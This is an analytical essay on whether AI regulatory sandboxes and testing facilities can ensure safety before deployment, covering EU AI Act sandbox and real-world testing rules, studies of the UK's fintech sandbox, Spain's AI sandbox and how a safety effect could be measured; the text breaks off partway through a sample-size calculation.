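# Can AI regulatory sandboxes and testing facilities reliably ensure safety before deployment?

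## What are AI sandboxes and testing facilities, and what would it mean for them to ensure safety?

In an AI regulatory sandbox, a regulator supervises the testing of a new AI system for a limited time, under a plan agreed with the developer. An AI testing facility is a laboratory, simulator, proving ground or instrumented site where people test AI systems under controlled conditions. Governments back both, partly to help companies bring products to market and partly to catch dangerous products before the public depends on them. How well sandboxes and testing facilities can catch dangerous products depends on the testing methods and on how "safe" is defined.

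Medical note-taking software shows the difficulty. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record, which the doctor should check before signing. One scribe dropped the word "null" from a test result that read "null demyelination", and a patient in England heard that they had demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis and other conditions. Another scribe wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue their Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, collected these cases. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 scribes were in use across the health service in England. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's regulator of medical devices, had not classified scribes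 as devices, so the rules that require evidence of safety and effectiveness before use did not apply to them.

A regulator that had to judge such a scribe before any clinic bought it could ask for laboratory tests on staged consultations, let a few clinics use the scribe under its supervision, or have someone check the product against a list of legal requirements. Different bodies do these jobs, and the names for the jobs overlap in confusing ways.

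### Who runs each kind of test, and what comes out of it

Regulatory sandboxes vary so much that they have no universally accepted definition, as the OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* notes. Some suspend a rule for the company during the trial, while others offer little more than legal advice. The EU's 2024 law on AI, the AI Act, defines a sandbox as a "controlled framework" that a public authority sets up so that providers can develop, train, validate and test an innovative system (*Article 3*, European Commission text). A provider is whoever develops the system and markets it under its own name. The authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons and, on request, gives the provider written proof of what it completed (amended Article 57, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter VI*), but neither document is a permit to sell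 the system.

Unlike a sandbox, a testing facility has no regulatory authority behind it. The EU's network of Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs) consists of four consortia, for health, farming and food, manufacturing, and cities. Universities and research institutes lead them, and developers come to them for tests and technical help. The European Commission's *Testing and experimentation facilities* puts the budgets at €40 to 60 million per project and limits the work to "Technology Readiness Levels 6 to 8", roughly from a working prototype to a finished system not yet proven in routine use. A TEF produces measurements and technical findings. The European Digital Innovation Hubs Network's *AI regulatory sandboxes* says that the facilities are permanent and deal with technical matters, while sandboxes deal with legal matters and are distinguished by the presence of the authorities.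 A TEF may also carry out the tests that a sandbox plan calls for.

Real-world testing means supervised testing on real users or in real workplaces before general release. The provider runs it, inside or outside a sandbox, to collect data on how the system performs in its intended use. The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions, according to the text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. "Real-world" can mean something different elsewhere. In the AI Airlock, the MHRA's sandbox for medical AI, a "real-world test environment" is a clinical setting where the trial has no effect on clinical care, according to the NHS's *Building on the spirit of exploration*.

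Conformity assessment is the procedure that establishes whether a product meets the legal requirements for sale. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system (one in a category such as recruitment, credit or medical devices) usually carries out the assessment itself, but in some cases an independent organisation called a notified body does it. A product that passes gains a legal status, shown by the CE mark. An exit report can serve as evidence in this procedure but does not replace it.

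All of these differ from a software sandbox, a term programmers used long before regulators did. A software sandbox isolates a program by restricting which files, devices and network connections it can reach. This lets a web page, for example, run its code without reading the rest of the disk. Engineers may well put an AI system in one during a test, but the isolation only limits the damage the system can do there and does not show whether a doctor will notice a missing "null".

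### From financial advice to AI

The regulatory sandbox comes from finance. In November 2015 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposed a "safe space" in which firms could test products without immediately facing all the usual regulatory consequences. In one example from the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), a firm would offer automated financial advice to a limited number of consumers, and human advisers would review each piece of advice before any transaction went through. The firm would learn how people used the platform and how its algorithm compared with human judgment. The FCA took from clinical trials the idea that customers might have to give informed consent.

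The FCA's scheme opened for applications in June 2016 and ran in six-month cohorts. Its main objective was competition. The FCA hoped for quicker and cheaper routes to market, easier access to finance, more products reaching consumers, and safeguards that it could help to build in. *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) lists the same benefits. Measuring how safe a product was did not feature among them, so the later AI schemes inherited a format designed for a different purpose.

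The European Commission proposed sandboxes for AI in April 2021, according to Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament, and the AI Act made them compulsory. Brazil launched a sandbox before it had an AI law, and Singapore brought companies together with outside technical testers. Utah set up an office in 2024 that can relax state rules for a company for up to two years. By 2025 there were more than 60 sandboxes for data, AI or technology worldwide, 31 of them national schemes focused on AI, according to figures in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*. But only one of the EU's 27 member states had a working sandbox in May 2026, when negotiators agreed to move the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*

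### Three meanings of "ensuring safety"

A developer, a regulator and a hospital manager might all agree that testing should ensure an AI scribe is safe, but each might mean something different by that.

In the least demanding sense, ensuring safety means finding faults so that the developer can fix them. Fox, Markham, Lail and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, looked for faults in three commercial AI scribes using 142 consultations. In one test scenario, the clinician suggested a thumb splint but then chose a wrist brace, and one of the scribes recorded the splint as applied. In an example from the OECD, Singapore's testers found that a chatbot handled English queries safely but leaked confidential information when a user wrote in Mandarin. One reproducible failure is enough to prove that a fault exists, without any statistics. But a list of faults doesn't show how many others remain,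 and an empty list may mean either that the product is good or that the testers missed the conditions in which it fails, such as queries in Mandarin.

In a stronger sense, ensuring safety means establishing a bound, or upper limit, on the rate of harm. For a medical AI system, the claim would be that in a particular use and patient group, no more than a fraction *p* of consultations will lead to harm of at least a given severity, and that the evidence supports this with a stated level of confidence. EU law already defines risk in similar terms, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (Article 3), but the definition sets no numerical limit, so someone has to choose one.

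Testers also have to choose what to count, and that choice can change how safe a system appears. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study in which Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes across 18 experimental set-ups. Hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the original data, appeared in 1.47% of the sentences, and 44% of those could affect diagnosis or treatment. That is about one seriously wrong sentence in 155. If a note ran to 25 sentences and the errors fell independently, about one note in seven would contain at least one such sentence.

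And an error in a draft is still not a harm. To get from one to the other takes a chain of factors:

harm per note = serious errors per note × share that the doctor misses × share of missed errors that injure someone

A laboratory can estimate the first factor. The other two depend on how tired the doctors are, how long the clinic runs, and what happens to the patient next. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on how trainee doctors should use scribes, notes that relying on human review assumes that the reviewer is competent and that the review happens, and finds that the published evidence addresses neither assumption. Even studies in working clinics can fail to measure the later factors. In the two-month pilot behind *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. They scored each error by the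 harm it might do if nobody corrected it, which is a sensible way to rank errors but doesn't measure how often patients were harmed.

The most demanding meaning is a guarantee that no serious harm will occur. It covers every future consultation, including those with accents, drugs and software updates that nobody has encountered yet. No number of safe consultations can prove such a guarantee, though a single harmful one would disprove it. Engineers can sometimes prove that software will never do a particular thing, if they can specify exactly what that thing is and the conditions under which the software will run. "A faithful record of what the doctor meant" is hard to specify that precisely.

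Precautions that protect people during a test provide little evidence that the product will be safe without them. The human advisers in the FCA's example would have stopped bad advice from costing the test customers money, and a medical device whose output nobody acts on can't hurt a patient. These precautions are worthwhile, but they can hide the product's risks. If an expert corrects every output during the trial, nobody learns what happens when an ordinary user fails to correct a mistake.

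When supporters of sandboxes write carefully, they mostly claim that sandboxes help find faults. The OECD says that supervised testing "can help to identify risks early", and under Article 57 the authorities' guidance and supervision are meant for "identifying risks" and testing the measures against them. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* states a more modest purpose for the Airlock, which is to understand "how current regulation performs in practice", so the faults it looks for are partly faults in the rules. Marcelin lists "safer products" among the benefits for consumers, but supporting that comparison would require knowing how similar products fared without a sandbox.

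Public statements often promise more. When the TEFs launched in June 2023, the organisers' press release, *Europe launches massive AI test facilities*, called them "a sort of safety filter" between new technologies and citizens, compared them with Euro NCAP's crash tests for cars, and referred to "testing and approval as a service". The comparison is odd because Euro NCAP awards star ratings and doesn't decide which cars may go on sale. In the same release, the coordinator of the manufacturing facility said only that providers could check whether their products "meet the customer needs". TechSpot's *Europe will invest $240 million to test AI systems* repeated the stronger message, reporting that the EU "wants to be sure" that new AI applications won't harm citizens' rights. A statement about new funding for the AI Airlock, in Digital Health's *MHRA secures £3.6m to expand AI regulatory sandbox*,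 moves within two sentences from uncovering "regulatory challenges early" to the ability to "ensure" that devices reach patients safely.

In such texts, "ensure" can be read as "try to", but a hospital choosing between two AI scribes may take the word literally, particularly if one of them has a sandbox exit report.

The title question therefore depends on what "ensure safety" means. If it means finding faults, the question is which faults the existing schemes miss, which they catch, and whether anyone repairs those before release. If it means establishing a bound, the question is how many cases a test needs, how closely they must match future patients and users, and whether results from a simulator hold in a clinic. If it means a guarantee, it is still unclear whether any test before release could support one, since the maker goes on changing the product afterward.

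## How does a system pass through an EU sandbox, and what does it hold at the end?

Suppose a company with twenty employees has written software that ranks job applicants and wants to sell it to employers across the EU. Recruitment is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so once the relevant rules apply, the company will have to show that its software meets requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight before putting it on sale. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) notes that entry to a sandbox is voluntary and isn't limited to high-risk systems. The company would apply to get a regulator's advice on what the requirements mean for its product, protection from fines while it works that out, and paperwork that might speed up the last stage before sale.

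Articles 57 to 61 of the Act set the rules for sandboxes, and the EU amended several of them in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires every member state to have at least one national sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. Countries can set one up jointly. The EU also postponed the high-risk requirements, to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If a country opened its sandbox on the last permitted day, the company would have four months before the Annex III requirements took effect, and under the draft procedure the authority could take three of those months to decide whether to admit it.

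The company could also skip this process if it lawfully sells its first copy before 2 December 2027. It could then keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design.

### Getting in

Most of the procedure depends on an implementing act, a set of detailed rules that the European Commission has to adopt under Article 58. The Commission's draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), was open for comment until 13 January 2026, according to the notice in the Commission's *Regulatory Sandboxes*. The Commission had not yet adopted the act according to an April briefing from the European Parliament, and it is unclear whether it has done so since. An adopted version should differ from the draft in at least two respects, because the draft still gives August 2026 as the deadline for national sandboxes and lawmakers in July added governance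 to the subjects the act must cover.

Under the draft, a system qualifies if it is not yet on the market or is about to undergo substantial modification. The authority then weighs whether the company needs the sandbox, how much regulators could learn from the project, and the project's public benefit, maturity, economic viability and degree of innovation. Small companies pay only exceptional costs, and unsuccessful applicants can appeal.

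The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, commented on the draft in March 2026. EDPS (2026) warns that authorities may find it "complex or even impossible" to judge economic viability, and the criterion has no basis in the Act. A bigger gap for safety is that authorities need not consider how much harm a system could do, or whether a trial would produce good evidence about that harm. A hiring tool that raises an interesting legal question could win a place ahead of a more dangerous one whose legal position is clear.

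That would fit the scheme's aims, which Article 57 (reproduced as amended in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*) lists as legal certainty, shared good practice, innovation and competitiveness, evidence for future rules, and faster access to the market. Safety appears elsewhere in the article, among the authority's duties while a project is running.

Longo, Bagni and Seferi (2025), in *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes' ecosystem*, warn that companies may also choose the more lenient of nearly 30 separate sandbox schemes. They recommend that countries run joint sandboxes, partly so that authorities short of experts can share the experts they have.

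Since July, the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, has also been allowed to open an EU-level sandbox, though it is not required to. The sandbox could take systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A company that builds its hiring software on someone else's language model would normally stay with a national authority.

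### The plan and the work

After the authority admits the company, the two agree on a sandbox plan. Under the draft, the plan must describe the system, the timeline, the objectives and activities, the legal requirements the project will examine, and whether the system processes personal data. If the risks warrant it, the plan also sets out safeguards and a procedure for reporting serious incidents. The draft does not require the parties to set in advance how many applications the software must rank, what error rate they would accept, or what result would count as failure. They can include such thresholds, and a careful authority would. But they can also change the plan midway if both agree, which allows them to remove a threshold that proves inconvenient.

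During the project, the authority advises the company on the requirements and helps it look for risks, particularly to health, safety and fundamental rights. Together they might find that the software marks people down for employment gaps, which would count against many mothers, and then test whether a fix works. The company could run the tests on its own premises or at one of the EU's testing facilities.

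Such work needs personal data, and joining a sandbox gives the company little extra right to use it. Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only under strict conditions and to develop systems that serve a substantial public interest in fields such as health or the environment. Hiring software for private employers would be unlikely to qualify. The company therefore needs an ordinary legal basis under data protection law before it can use, say, a client's old job applications. The EDPS asked the Commission to state this explicitly for systems outside Article 59.

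To check whether the software treats ethnic groups differently, the company may need to know the applicants' ethnicity. The new Article 4a allows it to process such sensitive data for bias checks in exceptional cases, if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

### Testing on real applicants

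A sandbox project may include tests in real-world conditions, in this case at an employer with actual vacancies. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that supplying a system for free can also count as putting it on the market, so the company can't avoid the rules by giving the software away and calling it a "beta".

Article 60 sets detailed conditions for real-world tests outside sandboxes. Inside a sandbox, the authority and the company agree on the safeguards under Article 58. Since July, their sandbox plan must also incorporate any real-world testing plan described in Article 60. Lawyers could dispute how many of Article 60's other conditions then apply, so a cautious company would meet them all.

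Outside a sandbox, the company submits its testing plan to the market surveillance authority, which polices products on the market. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The test can run for six months and be extended by up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it, and the employer must be able to reverse or disregard the software's recommendations, for example by interviewing a candidate it ranked last.

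Under Article 61, each applicant must give informed consent before taking part in a test. The company must explain the test's purpose and length, the right to refuse, and how to ask the employer to reverse or ignore a ranking. It must date and document the consent and give the applicant a copy. Applicants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and demand the deletion of their personal data. The Act makes an exception for law enforcement where asking for consent would prevent the test, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved.

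Consent protects people less in hiring than in many other settings. Someone who badly wants the job may fear that refusing will have consequences, even if assured in writing that it won't. Refusals also affect the evidence, because the applicants who remain may differ from those the software will rank once it is on sale.

If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it and act at once to reduce the risk. If it can't, it must suspend the test until it can, or end it. It also needs a procedure for promptly recalling the software, and it must tell the authority about any suspension and the final outcome. The authority can inspect without warning. Unlawful discrimination can count as a serious incident, because the Act's definition includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. But discrimination is hard to notice, because a qualified applicant who never hears back from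 an employer usually doesn't know why.

Before July 2026, Article 60 covered only the uses in Annex III. It now also covers AI in many regulated products, including medical devices. The maker of an AI scribe that counted as a high-risk device could use this route to test it in clinics, though the separate EU rules on testing medical devices would still apply. A new Article 60a lets member states permit tests of AI in cars, aircraft and, because of another July change, machinery. A country that wants such tests must first adopt a framework for them and notify the Commission. The new testing provisions apply from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

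Article 60a keeps most of the Article 60 protections, including consent and the time limit, but omits the condition that people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. The omission has a practical reason, since nobody can reverse a car's late braking. But it removes one of the stronger protections from tests of machines that can injure people directly.

### Who can stop a project

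A sandbox authority keeps its ordinary powers over participants. If testing reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 57 requires adequate mitigation. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority can suspend the testing or the company's participation, temporarily or permanently, and must inform the AI Office. The draft adds a breach of the sandbox plan as a ground for suspension. Oddly, it also treats a reasoned request from the participant as a case where "no mitigation is possible".

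The same paragraph of Article 57 requires authorities to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation", which could make decisions about the hiring software hard. Suppose that, after 200 rankings, older applicants seem to rank lower than their qualifications would suggest. The pattern might be chance, and officials who have spent months advising the company would have to decide whether it is a significant risk. They might want help from a specialist in discrimination law. The EDPS found no explicit guidance on when sandbox authorities should consult the bodies that protect fundamental rights, even though a risk to those rights can be a reason to stop a project. It suggested that the Commission clarify this.

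### Fines and damages

Article 57 treats the fines a company might owe the state separately from the compensation it might owe the people it tests on. If the company keeps to the plan and the terms of participation, and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities cannot fine it for infringing the AI Act. This protection extends to other laws only if the authorities responsible for them took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance. For example, the company is protected from data protection fines only if the data protection authority joins the project and advises on the applicants' records. The protection covers only fines, so the authority can still order the company to change or halt the test.

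Protection from fines may be worth less to a small company than it sounds. Article 99 caps fines for breaching the obligations on high-risk systems at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms. With a turnover of €2 million, the company would face a fine of at most €60,000. The requirements it is most likely to breach also will not apply until December 2027.

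The company, however, remains liable under EU and national law for any damage the experiment causes to third parties. If the software misread a foreign diploma and an applicant was turned down for a job as a result, the applicant could seek compensation under the conditions national law sets. The authority's agreement to the plan would not in itself protect the company.

One objection is that this liability keeps firms out. A start-up enters a sandbox because it doesn't yet know what the law requires or how its product will behave, and it has to bear the full cost of finding out. If the authority notes a serious incident in the exit report, a claimant's lawyer may also want to see it. A large company can insure itself or absorb a lawsuit, but a company of twenty people may prefer to experiment in-house. Sandboxes do have to compete for participants. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes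 under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) lists their attractiveness to providers as one of three challenges for member states, along with capacity and coordination.

The argument for liability is that someone bears the loss from a harmful test whatever the law says. Without liability, that would be the applicant, who has no control over the software and no share in the profits. Longo and colleagues are uneasy about lawmakers letting people's relations and economic interests be "so readily subjected to experimentation" in the first place. Liability also gives a company a reason to stop a test that is going badly, perhaps before the authority hears of it.

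The reply seems stronger, because the company would also be liable if it ran the same test outside a sandbox under Article 60. The sandbox mainly adds a paper trail. If that deters small firms, governments could subsidise their insurance without changing the applicants' right to compensation.

### What the exit papers are worth

When the project ends, the authority evaluates it against the objectives in the plan. The authority also provides an exit report, which the draft requires within two months. The company can ask for written proof of the activities that it "successfully carried out". This proof lists the types of activity and the legal requirements that the project examined, and states whether the company completed the project. "Successfully" refers to the activities, so if a test runs to plan and reveals that the software ranks older applicants unfairly, the company has still carried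 out the test successfully.

The exit report adds the main regulatory issues and how the parties resolved them, any serious incidents, and lessons for similar cases. An authority can include error rates and the number of cases they are based on, but the draft does not require either. The draft states that the report's purpose is "regulatory learning".

The two documents have some legal weight as evidence in conformity assessment. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take them "positively into account", in order to speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent". So an assessor cannot ignore an exit report, but can still conclude that the system fails.

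The draft states explicitly that leaving a sandbox is not an approval to sell the system and brings no presumption of conformity. A provider gets that presumption by following an official harmonised standard, and assessors then presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The papers also cannot replace the declaration of conformity, in which the provider formally takes responsibility for meeting the requirements.

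For the hiring software, the papers matter less at this stage than for many medical devices. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require a notified body. The hiring company assesses its own product and signs its own declaration, so in practice it has no outside assessor to show the exit report to. The report becomes more useful if a market surveillance authority later questions the product, because the authority has to give it some weight.

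Employers may never see the report. It becomes public only if the company and the authority both agree, although the draft would also let the authority publish non-confidential key findings. Companies have more reason to agree when their reports are favorable, so the published ones will probably look better than average. Authorities must also publish annual reports on their sandboxes, or abstracts of those reports. The full reports cover incidents and lessons, but an employer might not learn from either how often this product misjudges applicants.

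### Sandboxes outside the AI Act

On 4 December 2026, EU member states agreed a recommendation on common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general, The Brussels Times reported in *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). It does not change Articles 57 to 61. The Commission had proposed it on 9 September as a non-binding measure, according to Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026). Europalov, a Norwegian service that follows EU legislation, describes the proposal as a framework for areas that EU law does not yet cover.

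The recommendation encourages governments to set clear conditions on who can take part, who is liable, and how a product reaches the market after testing. It also encourages them to have a way to halt trials that are going wrong or might hurt people. Sandboxes of this kind can temporarily exempt participants from legal requirements, whereas the AI Act mainly protects them from fines. Divissenko reads the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up and build a shared culture of innovation.

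The recommendation also includes guidance on collecting and analysing results, and encourages member states and the Commission to work out together how to evaluate sandboxes. The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment for its proposal, according to the Dutch government's summary for parliament (1848.nl, *Fiche*, 2026).

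## Have earlier sandboxes made products safer?

Regulators have run sandboxes since 2016, long enough to check whether products that went through one later harmed fewer people than similar products that didn't. Economists have studied the oldest sandbox in some detail, but they measured financial outcomes rather than harm. The belief that sandboxes make products safer still rests mostly on reasoning about how they should work.

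### The case for sandboxes

Regulators who write rules for a new technology early have to guess at its effects. If they wait, they will know more, but by then hospitals or employers may have built their work around the technology, making it expensive to change. A sandbox offers a way out by letting officials watch a few systems at work while the rules are still drafts. The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, did this with stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the pound. Its *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) describes a group of prospective issuers that tested how the proposed requirements could work in practice, which gave officials evidence for their policy.

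Early testing should also save firms money. If the makers of an AI scribe find in a three-clinic trial that it drops words like "null", they can fix it before anyone else buys it. If they find out after 300 clinics have bought it, they also have to warn the clinics, help them check old records, and perhaps defend themselves in court.

Developers and regulators also each have information that the other lacks. The developer knows what data it trained the system on and how the system failed in-house, while the regulator knows how it interprets the law and what people have complained about in similar products. Outside a sandbox, a firm that finds a fault has a reason to keep quiet, since telling the regulator may lead to a fine. Protection from fines, such as the EU offers, gives firms less reason to hide faults, so officials may hear about problems that they would never have found by inspection.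 This is probably the best argument for sandboxes, because a testing facility can't offer the same protection.

Hilary Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes: One Decade On* (2025) quotes the law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe, who wrote in 2023 that a sandbox "can help ensure that AI systems are safe for use".

Each step is plausible, but the product that goes on sale is safer only if all of them work. The firm has to reveal the fault, officials have to see that it matters, and the firm has to fix it in the version it sells, not just the one it tests.

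### What the British studies measured

*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) examined whether entering the FCA's sandbox helped firms raise capital. It covered the first five groups of firms, which started between November 2016 and April 2019. The FCA accepted 118 of 375 applicants for these groups.

They couldn't simply compare accepted firms with rejected ones, because the FCA doesn't publish the names of those it turns down, and because it presumably picked the more promising firms. So they used the fact that firms entered at different times. A firm that entered in 2019 could serve as a comparison for one that entered in 2016, until it entered itself:

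effect of entry = change in funding among firms that have entered − change over the same period among firms still to enter

After the researchers removed large companies and firms with incomplete records, 56 firms remained. Firms that had entered the sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the next two years than those that had not yet entered, which is about $700,000 at the average deal size. Their chance of raising money in any given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 6.1%. The researchers also matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 outside firms of similar age, industry, location and business status, and again found a gain of about 15%. By early 2022, about 75% of the sandbox firms were still in business, compared with about 60% of the matched firms.

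None of these figures measures harm to customers. Cornelli and colleagues write that the sandbox was too young for them to judge its effects on consumers or financial stability, and that no systematic data existed on the firms' customers. Survival is a poor substitute for such data because a firm that sells unsuitable loans can attract investors and stay in business for years.

Firms' funding was already significantly higher in the first quarter after they entered the sandbox, when a six-month test would still have been running. Investors therefore seem to have responded partly to the FCA's decision to admit a firm. The researchers acknowledge that admission may have worked as a "stamp of approval". If customers see it the same way, they will trust a product on the basis of the firm's application, before testing is complete.

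Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five groups and reached a different conclusion. The sandbox seemed to select stronger firms more than it strengthened them. The researchers paired each sandbox firm with a fast-growing start-up founded in the same industry and year. The sandbox firms raised capital in 17% of quarters, against 13% for the matched start-ups, but they had also been doing better before they entered. They had raised capital in about 20% of quarters before entry and about 16% afterwards, a difference that was not statistically significant after adjusting for other factors.

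The two studies don't settle whether sandboxes help firms raise money. Hellmann and colleagues compared funding for only 38 pairs, so they could have missed a modest benefit, and they note that their statistical model differs from that of Cornelli and colleagues. Their result is still a reason for caution in studying safety, because if better firms enter sandboxes, their products may cause fewer accidents even if the sandbox does nothing.

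Hellmann and colleagues also found that when a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry two to three quarters later, and more of them raised money after a year. One possible reason is that new firms copied earlier ones. Britain's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform, which let the public buy shares in start-ups, agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same arrangement. An arrangement that a regulator accepts from one firm can therefore spread through an industry, whether or not it protects people well.

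### Allen's ten-year review

Allen, a law professor at American University, reviewed a decade of financial sandboxes to judge whether governments should copy them for AI. She found evidence that sandboxes benefit the firms that take part, but no evidence on whether the resulting products benefit anyone else or whether regulation has improved.

The FCA's 2017 assessment of its own sandbox listed four successes. Allen considers three of them mainly helpful to innovators. The fourth concerns consumer safeguards, and part of the FCA's evidence for it was that it had "worked with firms to develop bespoke safeguards for tests". This shows that the safeguards existed, but not that they protected anyone or that firms kept them after the test.

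The closest thing to evidence about safety in Allen's review is law professor Douglas Sarro's study of how Canadian securities regulators used sandboxes to supervise cryptocurrency trading platforms. Sarro found that the regulators tended to act only on risks that resembled familiar ones in ordinary securities, or after consumers had suffered harm serious enough to draw public attention. Supporters of sandboxes promise nearly the opposite, that officials will spot new dangers early. The regulators also kept supervising platforms with sandbox tools long after the platforms had nominally left. Still, crypto platforms in one country are a weak basis for predicting how sandboxes would work for, say, medical AI.

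Allen offers an explanation for such failures. Officials who have chosen a firm, advised it for months and announced its admission have a stake in its success. They also get much of their information about the product from the firm, so they may gradually adopt its view of which risks matter, which Allen calls "cognitive capture". She adds that regulators may be reluctant to share what they learn about "their" firms with other authorities. In the EU's sandboxes, the officials who advise a company may also have to decide whether to suspend its test, so the same problem could arise.

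She also doubts that regulators need a sandbox to learn. A 2019 report by a United Nations working group and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that regulators could resolve most questions raised in sandbox tests without live testing. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources their sandboxes would need. An office that answers firms' questions might provide much of the benefit for less money.

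Not all of this applies to AI. Allen mainly objects to sandboxes that suspend protective rules, whereas the EU's AI sandboxes mostly leave the rules in place and protect firms from fines. She also argues that generative AI may not be worth the trouble, citing, for example, a model that miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry", but that argument has dated badly. And a lack of evidence that sandboxes make products safer doesn't show that they fail to. But those who describe sandboxes as a safety filter bear the burden of proof, and after ten years they have little evidence.

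### What Spain's sandbox produced

Spain ran the EU's first AI sandbox under the AI Act, so its record is more directly relevant here than that of financial start-ups. It chose 12 high-risk systems from 44 applications and began work in April 2025. The systems came from six sectors, including employment, biometrics, critical infrastructure and healthcare products.

The Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA, describes the work in *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025). Participants received training and advice, then rehearsed the conformity assessment their systems would need before sale. Some checks covered paperwork and organisation, such as whether a firm could trace its data and whether a human could oversee the system. Others covered performance, including error rates, robustness and bias between demographic groups. These checks are sensible, and a firm that had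 never measured its error rate by age or sex might well find something to fix.

The main public product was a set of 16 guides, published in December 2025. Two introduce the AI Act, 13 cover technical requirements such as risk management, data governance and cybersecurity, and the last is a checklist tool. The guides are not binding, but firms can use them, even if they never entered the sandbox, while the official standards detailing the high-risk requirements are unfinished. AESIA planned to update the guides once the EU had amended the Act, which the EU did in July 2026.

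The sandbox closed in June 2026, when 11 of the 12 systems received diplomas. *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the closing statement from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, doesn't explain what happened to the twelfth. The firm may have run out of time or money, or the advisers may have found a fault that it couldn't repair, which could be the sandbox's greatest contribution to safety.

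The ministry lists "analysis and adaptation" of the systems as one of the programme's three phases, so some products probably changed. But in its statement the ministry doesn't name any fault found, any product changed or any error rate before and after. At the closing event María González Veracruz, the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, told participants their work showed that AI can be developed and deployed in safe and trustworthy environments. The published figures show that 11 systems completed the programme.

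The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, admitted ten participants to the trial version of its sandbox and then began to publish reports on individual projects. According to Research Live's *ICO releases first two regulatory sandbox reports*, one of the first covered Heathrow Airport's plan to automate passengers' journeys through the airport. Reports on single projects won't show how sandboxes affect safety on average, but outsiders can use them to follow a named product's later record.

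### How to measure a safety effect

A proper study would compare products that went through a sandbox with similar products that didn't, and measure the harm each group caused after release. The hardest part is making the groups similar.

Suppose careful firms cause 2 serious incidents per 100 products and careless firms cause 10. If 80% of the firms in a sandbox are careful, the sandbox group will have 3.6 incidents per 100 products. If only 40% of the firms outside are careful, the outside group will have 6.8. The sandbox products look almost twice as safe, although in this example the sandbox has changed nothing.

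A lottery would solve this problem. The regulator would first reject applicants that were ineligible or too dangerous to test, then choose participants at random from the rest. Sandboxes often have more applicants than places, so regulators already have to turn some away. Regulators that want the projects they can learn most from could choose some participants on merit and draw the others by lot. Without a lottery, they could score the applicants and compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it, who should be much alike.

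Harm is also hard to count, because firms that have spent months reporting to a regulator may report more incidents afterwards, which would make the sandbox look harmful. It would be better if independent auditors examined both groups in the same way, without knowing which products had been in the sandbox. For AI scribes, they could compare a random sample of notes with recordings of the consultations and check what happened to the patients.

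Researchers must also track every product from the day of the lottery, including those that never go on sale. A study limited to released products would miss the cases where a sandbox succeeds by leading a firm to abandon a dangerous product. Researchers should report total harm as well as the rate, because sandboxes may help products grow. If incidents per user fall by 10% but the firm uses its new capital to reach 30% more users, the number of incidents rises by 17%. Whether that is worse overall depends on what the additional users would have had instead.

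Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 20% of products would normally cause a serious incident in their first year, and a sandbox cuts this to 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of products needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

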